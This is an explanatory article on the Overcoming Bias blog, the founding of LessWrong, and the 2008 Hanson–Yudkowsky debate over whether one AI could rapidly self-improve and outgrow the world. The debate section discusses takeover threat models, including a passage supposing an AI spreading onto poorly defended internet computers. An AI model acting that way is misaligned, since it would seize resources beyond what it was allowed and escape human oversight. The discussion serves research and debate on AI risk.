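# Overcoming Bias: Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog and the AI-Foom debate

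## How Overcoming Bias began and how LessWrong split from it

Overcoming Bias is a blog about why people believe false things and how they might believe fewer of them. The economist Robin Hanson started it in November 2006 with other authors, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky soon became its second main writer. In late 2008 the two debated there whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's employer later published the exchange as a book. A few months after the debate, Yudkowsky left to found LessWrong, a community site. Hanson still writes Overcoming Bias, now on Substack.

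### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2006

Hanson came to blogging with tenure and a background in several fields. According to his autobiography, which the prediction-market site Midas Oracle reprinted as *Robin Hanson: My best idea was prediction markets*, he studied physics and the philosophy of science at the University of Chicago, then spent nine years researching artificial intelligence, Bayesian statistics and hypertext at Lockheed, at NASA and on his own. He then took a doctorate in social science at Caltech and joined the economics faculty at George Mason University in Virginia. Since 1988 he had promoted prediction markets, in which people bet on whether something will happen and the price of a bet gives a running estimate of its probability. He helped to design one for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2003 the press reported on it and senators denounced it. Hanson thinks the row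 tipped his 2005 tenure decision in his favour, since his colleagues rather liked it, and tenure gave him the freedom to blog.

Yudkowsky was self-taught and worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its founding to July 2000. Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose final goals are good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he had tried to describe a design for one and the ways an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's. Much of his later blogging served the second task.

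Their dispute about AI uses a few special terms. Foom is a very fast, local rise in one AI's abilities, in weeks or hours, that leaves it far ahead of everything else. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements, would cause this rise. Foom is an extreme case of local takeoff, which is rapid growth confined to one project or machine rather than shared across the world economy. Foom is more plausible if innovation is lumpy, meaning that progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones, because whoever takes a large step first gains a large lead.

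Other terms come from Hanson's side. In his economic history, a growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate; farming brought one and industry another. "Em" is his word for a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain. He also relies on the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases, rather than the inside view, which means forecasting from a model of how the particular case works. To estimate what a new bridge will cost, someone taking the outside view checks how far over budget earlier bridges ran, while someone taking the inside view adds up the steel, concrete and wages.

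### The group blog

Hanson opened Overcoming Bias on 20 November 2006 with a post called "How To Join". On the launch page, the founders wrote that human minds are prone to overconfidence and wishful thinking, and also to believing they have already corrected for this. They proposed that people spend a bit less effort on each particular topic and a bit more on how to be less biased in general. Posts could cover patterns of self-deception, statistical tools, aids to gathering data, or institutions that discourage bias.

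Almost anyone could comment, but would-be authors had to email Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay on the subject, which could be one already published elsewhere. Hanson at first preferred the word "forum" to "blog". In *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery*, he explained to Chris Masse, who ran Midas Oracle, that "forum" suggested scholars talking mainly to each other while outsiders listened in. But the organisers soon asked the blog's writers, in a note titled *Contributors*, to make half their posts accessible to a wide readership, because most readers would leave if they saw only formal epistemology.

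The blog's contributors disagreed about what a bias was. Within the first week Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, defined it as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes beliefs in one direction. The next day Hanson answered that "cheaply avoidable error" was the better target, and Yudkowsky wanted to start from observed patterns of error and leave the definition for later. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts from the first three and a half weeks, including these. Hanson wrote 24 of them, the cryptographer Hal Finney nine and Yudkowsky only five.

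An early snapshot of the site listed 21 contributors, several of them economists and philosophers, but most treated it as a sideline. Peter McCluskey wrote in *New blog* (2006) that he planned to post between once a month and once a week. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote there because he found arguing with people he probably disagreed with "fun (albeit frustrating)" (Gelman, 2009). In *Misc Meta*, at the end of 2007, Yudkowsky counted eight people who had written ten or more posts: Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, Gelman, Stuart Armstrong, David Balan, James Miller and himself. Hanson later recalled on Overcoming Bias' *About* page that the blog had a few dozen authors in all, and that he and Yudkowsky had written most of the posts.

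### The tie to the Future of Humanity Institute

Readers took the blog for an Oxford project, with good reason, since its launch page carried the words "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute", which was part of the university. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) announced the blog three days after its launch and described it as part of the institute. In October 2008 a reader who writes as nameandnature still recommended it to friends as the institute's blog.

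Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, its money came from a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford by the technology entrepreneur James Martin. The institute's share was small, but enough to pay a few people for three years. Hanson became a research associate there at about the time the blog began. The institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), counts the start of Overcoming Bias as part of the institute's public outreach.

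The Future of Humanity Institute lent its name and several of its people, but there is little evidence that it did more. The launch page carried a disclaimer that neither the institute nor the university endorsed the authors' opinions, and Hanson later wrote on the *About* page that none of the supporting organisations had paid anyone to blog. The only recorded offer of money came in November 2008, when the institute and the Singularity Institute both volunteered to fund new software. It is fair to call Overcoming Bias "the blog of the Future of Humanity Institute" because the institute sponsored it, but the phrase is misleading if it suggests that Oxford chose the posts.

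The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In a parting statement, its staff blamed growing administrative trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

### The Sequences

Yudkowsky wrote only five posts in the first weeks. From August 2007 through May 2009 he wrote daily, because he thought a compulsory deadline would make him faster. In *Overcoming Bias*, he calls the experiment "a smashing success". In November 2007 he wrote 40,965 words of posts, not counting comments, and complained of feeling tired. At that pace, he would have written about 900,000 words over the twenty-two months.

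The result was the Sequences, a linked series of essays on reasoning, science, minds and values, which he meant people to read in order. Some teach habits of thought, such as noticing when an opinion is second-hand, or questioning a long-held belief while being willing to give it up. Others explain natural selection and why we should not mistake its products for the work of a sensible designer. In January 2009 he finished a run of essays on "Fun Theory", about what would make a very long future worth living in. MIRI published the material as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015.

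The essays depend heavily on one another. One reader, nameandnature, admired the clear writing but could not work out what conclusion the series on morality was leading to, and noted that commenters sometimes had to tell Yudkowsky he was covering old philosophical ground. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a review of the book, defends the long detours. It says that many people think they know one simple principle that would make a superintelligent AI safe, and that Yudkowsky needed the essays on evolution and on losing sight of one's purposes before he could explain why they are wrong.

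### "Value is Fragile"

That explanation is the essay *Value is Fragile*, which the GreaterWrong archive dates to 29 January 2009. Yudkowsky argues in it that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He says this claim draws on more of his Overcoming Bias writing than any other statement does.

Yudkowsky begins with an opponent who finds this parochial and asks why a galaxy of minds quite unlike ours shouldn't find value in goals of their own. He doesn't object to strange minds, incomprehensible pleasures or alien ways of life, and says the future will contain them if things go right. But he denies that such a future would come about by itself, and argues that if the chain of inheritance is broken, the result will probably be dull.

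To show why, Yudkowsky imagines minds that each lack one human value but have almost all the others. One lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds a single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done none of these things. A third values everything except subjective experience, so real discoveries go on with nobody there to enjoy them. He is unsure whether this third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

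A superintelligence would see its goals as a mistake and rewrite them only if it had some standard by which they were mistaken. A paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a powerful AI with an arbitrary goal, chooses whatever action leads to the most paperclips, and it would judge a proposed change to its goals the same way. The standard by which a universe of paperclips is bad exists physically in human brains, and if it disappears from there, nothing will remain that would want to bring it back.

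Yudkowsky rejects the subtler hope that any successful mind will develop useful values such as boredom, which evolved because it helped our ancestors. He distinguishes instrumental values, which an agent holds for the sake of something else, from terminal values, which it holds for their own sake. Trying new things was once a means to survival and reproduction, but natural selection turned it into an emotion that people feel whether or not it helps them reproduce. A mind that simply maximizes some quantity doesn't need that emotion. It can explore like a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who tries different machines for as long as he expects the search to increase his total winnings, then plays the best one for the rest of the night. Yudkowsky argues that most possible maximizers would explore only about that much.

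The essay mostly states a conclusion rather than proving it. Yudkowsky says that the full defence would take him back through 75% of his posts, and he declines to summarise it. Later retellings have also made the claim stronger. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* entry compares human value to a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Every digit of a phone number is essential, but Yudkowsky claims only that more than one dimension of human value is, and he says outright that some losses would be survivable.

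Hanson replied under the essay that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this grand conclusion. He asked whether the universe had just been terribly lucky to produce human-like values in the first place. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. Another commenter questioned what looks like the weaker premise, that some agent could pursue its goal relentlessly. A slightly wrong goal ruins everything only if an agent can do this, which takes an overwhelming and lasting advantage over everyone else. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) includes the condition in its definition of value fragility, under which slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions "when subject to extreme optimization". Hanson and Yudkowsky had spent the end of 2008 arguing about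 whether any one AI could gain such an advantage.

### The split

On 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky announced in *Whither OB* that he and Hanson both wanted to write less. Hanson would cut back once the two had held their "long-awaited Disagreement" about AI, and Yudkowsky was far behind schedule. He thought they could recruit perhaps seven good authors to write a post a week each, open the site to its readers, or close it and leave the archive online.

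Closing seemed premature for a blog with more than a quarter of a million page views a month. Its most popular post was "My Favorite Liar", by a reader named Kai Chang, about a professor who slipped one false statement into every lecture. Yudkowsky wondered what would happen if a tenth of the readers sent in one story that good. Neither he nor Hanson had time to vet them all, so readers would have to sort them by voting. He proposed to keep Overcoming Bias going at a slower pace and start a community site alongside it. Many commenters were happy with fewer posts, but others expected voting to lead to groupthink. One called the blog the "Robin and Eliezer show" and doubted that it could survive as anything else.

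In January 2009, the plan was for Overcoming Bias to serve as the front page of the new site, LessWrong, with editors promoting the best LessWrong posts to it. Yudkowsky, Hanson and "Nick", presumably Bostrom, revised that plan before the test version of LessWrong went live on 26 February. Posting opened on 5 March.

LessWrong was more open to new writers than Overcoming Bias, whose topics had drifted, and had a narrower purpose. On its *About* page, Yudkowsky dedicated the site to "refining the art of human rationality". Instead of sending Hanson an essay, a newcomer who wanted to post needed 20 points of karma, which other users awarded by voting on comments. The software, which programmers adapted from Reddit's, hid comments whose score fell to minus three. Editors still chose which posts to promote to the front page. The Future of Humanity Institute lent its name to this site too, again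 with a disclaimer.

Yudkowsky moved his old posts to LessWrong to seed the new site and had the old addresses redirected there. Masse, at Midas Oracle, thought this looked like a purge, especially because four posts by the economist Justin Wolfers had stayed on Overcoming Bias. Hanson corrected him, explaining that Yudkowsky had chosen to leave to build a community with "fancy comment karma software" and had asked for his posts to be moved, and that nobody else had asked for this. Hanson then turned Overcoming Bias into a personal blog on whatever interested him.

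## The 2008 debate over whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky wanted to debate their disagreement before they cut back their blogging, and the debate took up much of November and December 2008. They answered each other in posts and comments, and Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. MIRI's book of the exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), also includes a few related posts from other dates.

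Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They differed most over whether a single hand-coded AI might go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson objected to the claim that foom would be local, while most critics, Yudkowsky noted, objected to the claim that it would be fast.

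### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate with a business plan based on tools that improve one another. Tools help people make other tools, sometimes in a circle where A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve quickly. Such bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted only three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

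UberTool is an imaginary company that thinks it has found the next such set of tools. It plans to spend millions using the tools to improve one another in a quick burst, keeping the main results to itself, and to emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists. Because the prize was so large, even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, so he asked what would convince them that UberTool had one.

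The next day Hanson offered a real case, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at building tools. Engelbart understood early what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that built many of them. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any group was ever in a position to outgrow the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it was this one. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at building tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

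Hanson doubted that a missing idea explained the failure. He thought that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have made little difference to Engelbart. He argued that most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and that no small team can supply them all. He asked why anyone who doesn't believe in UberTool should believe that a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would take over the world this way.

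He made the same point about cities in a 2010 post included in the book. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised themselves on it, and no one fully understands why the arrangement works. Yet nobody fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect city and use the profits to conquer everyone else. Cities work because they get many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

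### Three growth modes and a fourth

Engelbart is only one case, and Hanson bases his broader argument on the history of economic growth. He argues that humanity has passed through three growth modes, each far faster than the one before. The figures below come from his earlier work on long-term growth.

| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | about 225,000 years | |
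| Farming | 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If a fourth mode comes and speeds up growth by about as much as the last two did, by a factor of 60 to 250, the world economy's doubling time would fall from fifteen years to between three weeks and three months. Yudkowsky quoted a faster forecast of Hanson's, with a doubling time of a week to a month and a transition lasting a few years at most. Hanson was not very confident in it. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke, he put the probability of a break at between a quarter and a half.

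The statistician Haggstrom (2013) objected in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* that Hanson's data set of two jumps is too small to extrapolate from, and that Hanson says too little about mechanisms to suggest that the pattern will continue.

Hanson predicted an economy that doubles every month, but he denied that one project would own it. He thought the size of a leader's advantage depends largely on how easily others can copy it. Early humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees because useful genes do not cross from one species to another. Farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because their neighbours could watch, imitate, trade and hire. Unless some new barrier to copying appears, leads in the next transition should resemble those in farming and industry.

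Hanson guessed that ems would probably bring that transition about. Once a project with a 1% chance of producing an em cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try, and he didn't expect the leader to stay much more than a year ahead. Shulman replied that a year might be enough. If running an em cost less than an engineer's wages, a project could make millions of copies of its best engineers and have them work on making ems even cheaper. With enough computers, it could use each saving to run more ems, which would look for further savings. Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. Being good at making ems makes a company rich, he argued, but it doesn't necessarily make the company better than other rich investors at finding ways to make ems cheaper. His answer is weaker if, as Shulman argued, the ems themselves find the savings.

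### Yudkowsky's model of intelligence

Yudkowsky thought growth rates were the wrong thing to look at. He began with optimization, by which he meant hitting a small target in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging the parts of a car will almost certainly not produce anything you can travel in. An optimizer, such as natural selection or an engineer, can reliably produce working arrangements that chance almost never would.

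He then distinguished the optimizer from its products. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not change how natural selection works. Very few of its products have changed it, and one that did, sexual reproduction, marks an epoch in the history of life. Similarly, human brains produce science and technology, but a physicist's brain has the same basic parts as the first farmer's. So for nearly all of history, an almost fixed optimizer has made better and better products. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would break this pattern, because its products would include a better optimizer.

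Even without such an AI, progress can be uneven. In what Yudkowsky called a cascade, one development opens the way to the next. For example, farming kept people in one place, which led them to trade repeatedly. They then needed records of debts, so they invented writing, and none of these steps required anyone to think harder. Another source of uneven progress is an insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics.

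In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Physicists use the letter k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth layer and the fifty-seventh. With the fifty-seventh in place, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, so the reactor behaved very differently with 57 layers than with 56.

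Yudkowsky also used k loosely for recursive self-improvement, to mean the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, and he readily acknowledged that such recursion often stalls. If an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, is run on itself and becomes 20% faster, it can search a little further for savings. That brings the total gain to 24%, then to 24.8%, but never past 25%. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, went further. It had rules of thumb for solving problems and could revise them, including the rules it used for revising rules. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then it stopped finding improvements, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought that it lacked insight and was searching almost blindly.

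Yudkowsky gave the same answer about Engelbart. A word processor makes it much easier to cut and paste, but the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and a mouse doesn't improve the parts of the brain that do this. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work was fighting the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%. His team also depended on the rest of the world for nearly all its technology. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it uses, improving its own work by 50% makes it just 0.5% faster. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

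Haggstrom was not sure this settled the matter. Perhaps writing is 2% of research and the thinking inside an AI's "brain" would be 90%, but each is only part of the work. As the AI speeds up its own 90%, the remaining 10%, such as running experiments and getting equipment, should increasingly limit its progress. Yudkowsky could reply that a clever enough AI would speed those tasks up too, but Haggstrom wondered why one couldn't say the same of word processors.

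### The equations

Yudkowsky put the effect of recursion into symbols in his post "Recursive Self-Improvement". Suppose that you own a bond and spend the interest every year. The total you have received grows in a straight line: $10 after one year, $20 after two. If y is the total and t is time, then

y = f(t), which in this case is y = mt.

Now suppose that you use each payment to buy more bonds. The rate of growth now depends on how much you have already accumulated instead of on the date, so the equation becomes

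dy/dt = f(y), which in this case is dy/dt = my.

Leaving out constants, the solution is y = e^(mt), which is compound interest.

In Yudkowsky's account, evolution built brains, brains worked out methods such as science, those methods produced knowledge, and people used the knowledge to solve problems. Natural selection stayed roughly constant while it improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace. Brains then stayed roughly constant while technology grew exponentially or a little faster. He thought a self-improving AI would connect the end of this chain to its beginning, because the problems it solved could include how to design a better brain for itself. He expected such an AI either to level off or to improve explosively, which he called going "foom". Growth at a pace that people could comfortably follow would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

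In Yudkowsky's simplified example, computers double in speed every eighteen months, and the researchers who design them are themselves software running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. If y is the time the researchers have experienced, then dy/dt = e^y, and the solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at the finite time C. Yudkowsky did not think this would literally happen, because physical limits would intervene, and he considered faster minds less interesting than better ones. He wanted to show that running on computers is quite different from using them. He guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the eighteen months to perhaps seventeen.

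How much this proves depends on the strength of the feedback. A simple model (the writer's own, not from the debate) illustrates this. An AI's ability y starts at 1 and grows according to dy/dt = y^a, where a larger a means ability helps more in gaining further ability.

- If a = 1/2, then y = (1 + t/2)², which is polynomial growth. Ability reaches 36 at t = 10.
- If a = 1, then y = e^t, which is exponential growth. Ability reaches about 22,000 at t = 10.
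- If a = 2, then y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

All three systems are recursive because ability feeds on itself. They are also very hard to tell apart at first, with values of about 1.10, 1.11 and 1.11 at t = 0.1. So we can't tell from a feedback loop alone whether to expect foom, and we may not be able to tell from early growth either. We need to know a, which nobody in 2008 knew how to measure for an AI.

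Yudkowsky offered some indirect evidence that returns do not diminish sharply. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, not a hundred times, and evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Hanson replied that the modest difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to show this.

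Hanson's main answer to the equations was a post about start-ups. Dot-com companies were notorious for "hockey stick" sales forecasts, which stayed flat at first and then shot upward. Hanson described a founder who studies many models of demand and finds that nearly all of them show either very slow or very fast growth. The founder tells investors that even a 0.1% chance of fast growth makes the company a bargain. Hanson argued that investors should not believe this, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, no matter how many models show explosive growth. He added that economies are full of feedback loops. For example, cheaper transport widens markets, wider markets allow more specialised firms, and some of those firms make transport cheaper again. Most such loops do not produce accelerating growth, partly because people pick the easiest improvements first.

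Yudkowsky cited Microsoft and Google as evidence that hockey-stick growth sometimes happens. He also insisted that an AI's feedback loop was different in kind because the AI would be improving the very thing that makes the improvements. Cheaper transport doesn't do that, but the difference doesn't establish how strongly each improvement would speed up the next.

### Why one AI and not many

Even in a very fast takeoff, all AI projects might advance together, so Yudkowsky also had to argue that one AI would pull ahead of the rest. He mainly argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard to use each other's improvements, and that humans would find it harder still, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a biological brain. A successful AI might also spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, for instance by taking over poorly defended computers on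 the internet, whereas brains in the human line grew only about fivefold over some five million years.

The two came closest to identifying their central disagreement in the comments under one of Yudkowsky's posts. Hanson asked what barrier would stop innovations from spreading between AIs as they spread between people. Yudkowsky thought the obvious answer was that the innovations would be changes to brains. Hanson said this was the key point, and that he was still waiting for Yudkowsky to argue it clearly.

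### Which evidence to trust

Much of the debate was about how to forecast something that has never happened. Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view, or forecasting from similar past cases, works well for familiar kinds of project, where planners are too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. But he thought that when the underlying causes change, people who take the outside view end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. He preferred what he called the weak inside view, which means working through the causes and drawing only rough conclusions where the evidence is lopsided. For example, human engineers produced the steady improvement in computer chips. If minds running a million times faster replaced them, he argued, progress should speed up, even if no one can say by how much.

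Yudkowsky's strongest example of the weakness of analogy was the origin of life. Someone who had watched the universe for billions of years and seen only stars and rocks could not have predicted squirrels from similar past events. They would have had to think about what happens when a molecule copies itself with occasional errors. Yudkowsky admitted that he might not have managed this himself.

Hanson disliked the contrast between deep causes and surface analogies. Everyone has to leave out some details, he argued, so we should judge simplifications by whether they have proved useful. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics against data and against each other, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own concepts and few others had adopted them. It is easy to invent a theory about the distant future, so Hanson wanted people to test new ideas on nearby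 matters, where we know a lot, before applying them to remote ones.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against past growth. He reasoned that if changes to the optimizer matter most, they should coincide with the largest jumps in growth. Human culture should then have produced a larger jump than farming or industry, and writing and science should have set off the later jumps. But the three jumps look similar in size, and few early farmers could write, so writing did little for their crops. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to make such predictions. He argued that the speed of optimization can't be inferred from population or output, since a better-designed wolf may leave the number of wolves unchanged or even reduce it. Hanson replied that if the theory did not connect to the historical record, he hoped it connected to some other data. This is probably his best point in the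 debate, because a theory that can explain any pattern of past growth gives little reason for confidence about future growth.

Yudkowsky did better when he applied the same standard to Hanson. Hanson had cited a paper of his own that used a standard growth model to explore what happens when machines can do human work. Yudkowsky read it and found that the machines became cheaper but never thought faster than people. He asked whether the theory still counted as tested once Hanson had applied it to minds unlike any that economists had studied. Hanson explained that simple models combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky thought this hid the point in dispute, because a hundred times as many researchers are not the same as a hundred times as many years, just as nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Hanson conceded that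 a model could reasonably give speed its own effect on research.

### The 2011 debate and the 2013 book

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI asked Kaj Sotala in spring 2012 to summarise and analyse the dispute, and Sotala had a draft that November. MIRI included his summary in the 2013 book, along with a transcript of the live debate and a new technical report by Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

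The report brings Yudkowsky's vocabulary somewhat closer to Hanson's by treating the question as one about returns on investment, meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Haggstrom found that the report repeated many points from 2008 but argued them more rigorously and systematically, with some new insights. He thought Sotala's 56-page summary was competent and fair but added very little to the posts. The disagreement remained unresolved. Haggstrom found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book, but he said he did not know which of the two was right.

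## How the debaters' predictions compare with AI since 2008

Foom has neither happened nor become impossible, so the debate's main question is still open. But Hanson and Yudkowsky also made side predictions about how AI would develop, and many of those can now be checked. A LessWrong reviewer graded them in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023).

To avoid cherry-picking, the reviewer took predictions from a single document, MIRI's book of the debate, and compared the two men with each other. The reviewer considered only predictions on which strong evidence had arrived, and mostly those that one of the debaters had made more than once. Yudkowsky won a point if the next fifteen years would have surprised someone who believed Hanson in 2008 more than someone who believed Yudkowsky, and vice versa. Hanson did a little better overall on this test, though the reviewer could see a case for anything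 from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

### Cyc and brain emulations

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people enter by hand. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from his earlier program EURISKO that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson thought Cyc was promising, and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. He thought the chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc might understand little beyond the number four.

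Modern AI systems don't need Cyc. Its makers still have customers, and people can audit its reasoning in a way they can't audit a neural network's, but the reviewer didn't think this vindicated the prediction. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc might hold too little information, or hold it in the wrong format. Half of Lenat's lesson has held up, because language models need an enormous amount of knowledge, but they get it from text instead of from people typing in facts.

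Hanson also thought ems were slightly more likely to arrive than hand-coded AI, while Yudkowsky expected AI first. AI has since advanced a great deal, and the reviewer judged ems to be as far off as they were in 2008. This was only a small win for Yudkowsky, because both men had given very wide ranges for when either technology would arrive.

### Whether AIs would share what they learn

Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff relied on AIs of different designs being unable to use each other's improvements, and in 2008 nearly every AI project had its own design. He also expected AIs to have trouble trading knowledge, even if they shared a design. If two AIs each formed their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, their later thoughts about apples would in effect be in different languages.

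Hanson saw the variety of AI designs as a sign of a young technology. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail before people settled on what worked. He expected AI designs to converge too, which would make sharing easier.

Most leading AI systems have converged on the transformer, a type of neural network, so an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text. Engineers routinely start a new task from what a network has already learned. They can also average the internal numbers of two image generators developed from the same earlier model and get a sensible blend. The reviewer sided with Hanson on both the sharing of knowledge and the sharing of improvements.

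Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about sharing knowledge, replying that developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse nothing. He said he would have expected this under Yudkowsky's model and found it very surprising under Hanson's. His point seems fair, since no large market in ready-made AI knowledge has appeared. But whether a local takeoff happens depends at least as much on whether methods spread, and they plainly do.

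When methods fail to spread, secrecy is a likelier cause than incompatible designs. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company wouldn't need to hide its methods from rivals who couldn't use them. So Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about what would keep methods from spreading, although trade secrets could still protect a lead.

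### Compute, human knowledge and simple designs

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than better hardware. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". That is close to what happened in 2012 with AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually credited with starting the deep learning boom. Its developers used graphics chips, which let them train a far larger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months.

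The reviewer sided with Hanson on this question, and readers argued about it. One asked whether it would be a big win for Yudkowsky if a model could match another ten times its size with a tenth of the training compute. Another answered that even the estimates most favorable to Yudkowsky give algorithms only about half the credit, when he had expected them to dominate. Yudkowsky has since attributed the reliance on huge compute to researchers' limitations rather than to any basic fact about computer science. He may be right, and nobody has shown that a desktop can't run a human-level mind. But his view failed as a forecast of how people would build AI, and that view had made a takeover from someone's basement seem plausible.

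Hanson also thought an AI would need a great deal of the knowledge that people have built up over centuries, while Yudkowsky thought the right architecture could do without most of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge. The language models that came later learn from a large fraction of everything people have written. Christiano would have given the point to Hanson. The reviewer leaned the same way but thought the original predictions were too vague to declare either man the winner.

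More recent progress seems to fit Yudkowsky's predictions a little better. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models therefore learn partly from their own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did, but they still start from human text.

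Yudkowsky has also counted GPT-3 in his favour, since this 2020 language model handled many kinds of task with one fairly simple network. By his account, Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specialised domains, and Yudkowsky had answered that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". The reviewer searched the book for this remark and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky does say there that an AI able to replace a human in biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs, but this predicts that capable AI will be broad rather than that it will be simple.

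Yudkowsky came closer to arguing for simplicity when he guessed that about ten insights, or perhaps just one or two important ones, would take AI from below human level to above it. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements. The reviewer thought that if this was the disagreement, Hanson was closer to being right, and cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

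Overall, Christiano thought Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson had an equally obvious one on the importance of compute, on massive investment, and on large projects that sell their output to the world. He thought that in each case one man had been basically right and the other clearly very wrong.

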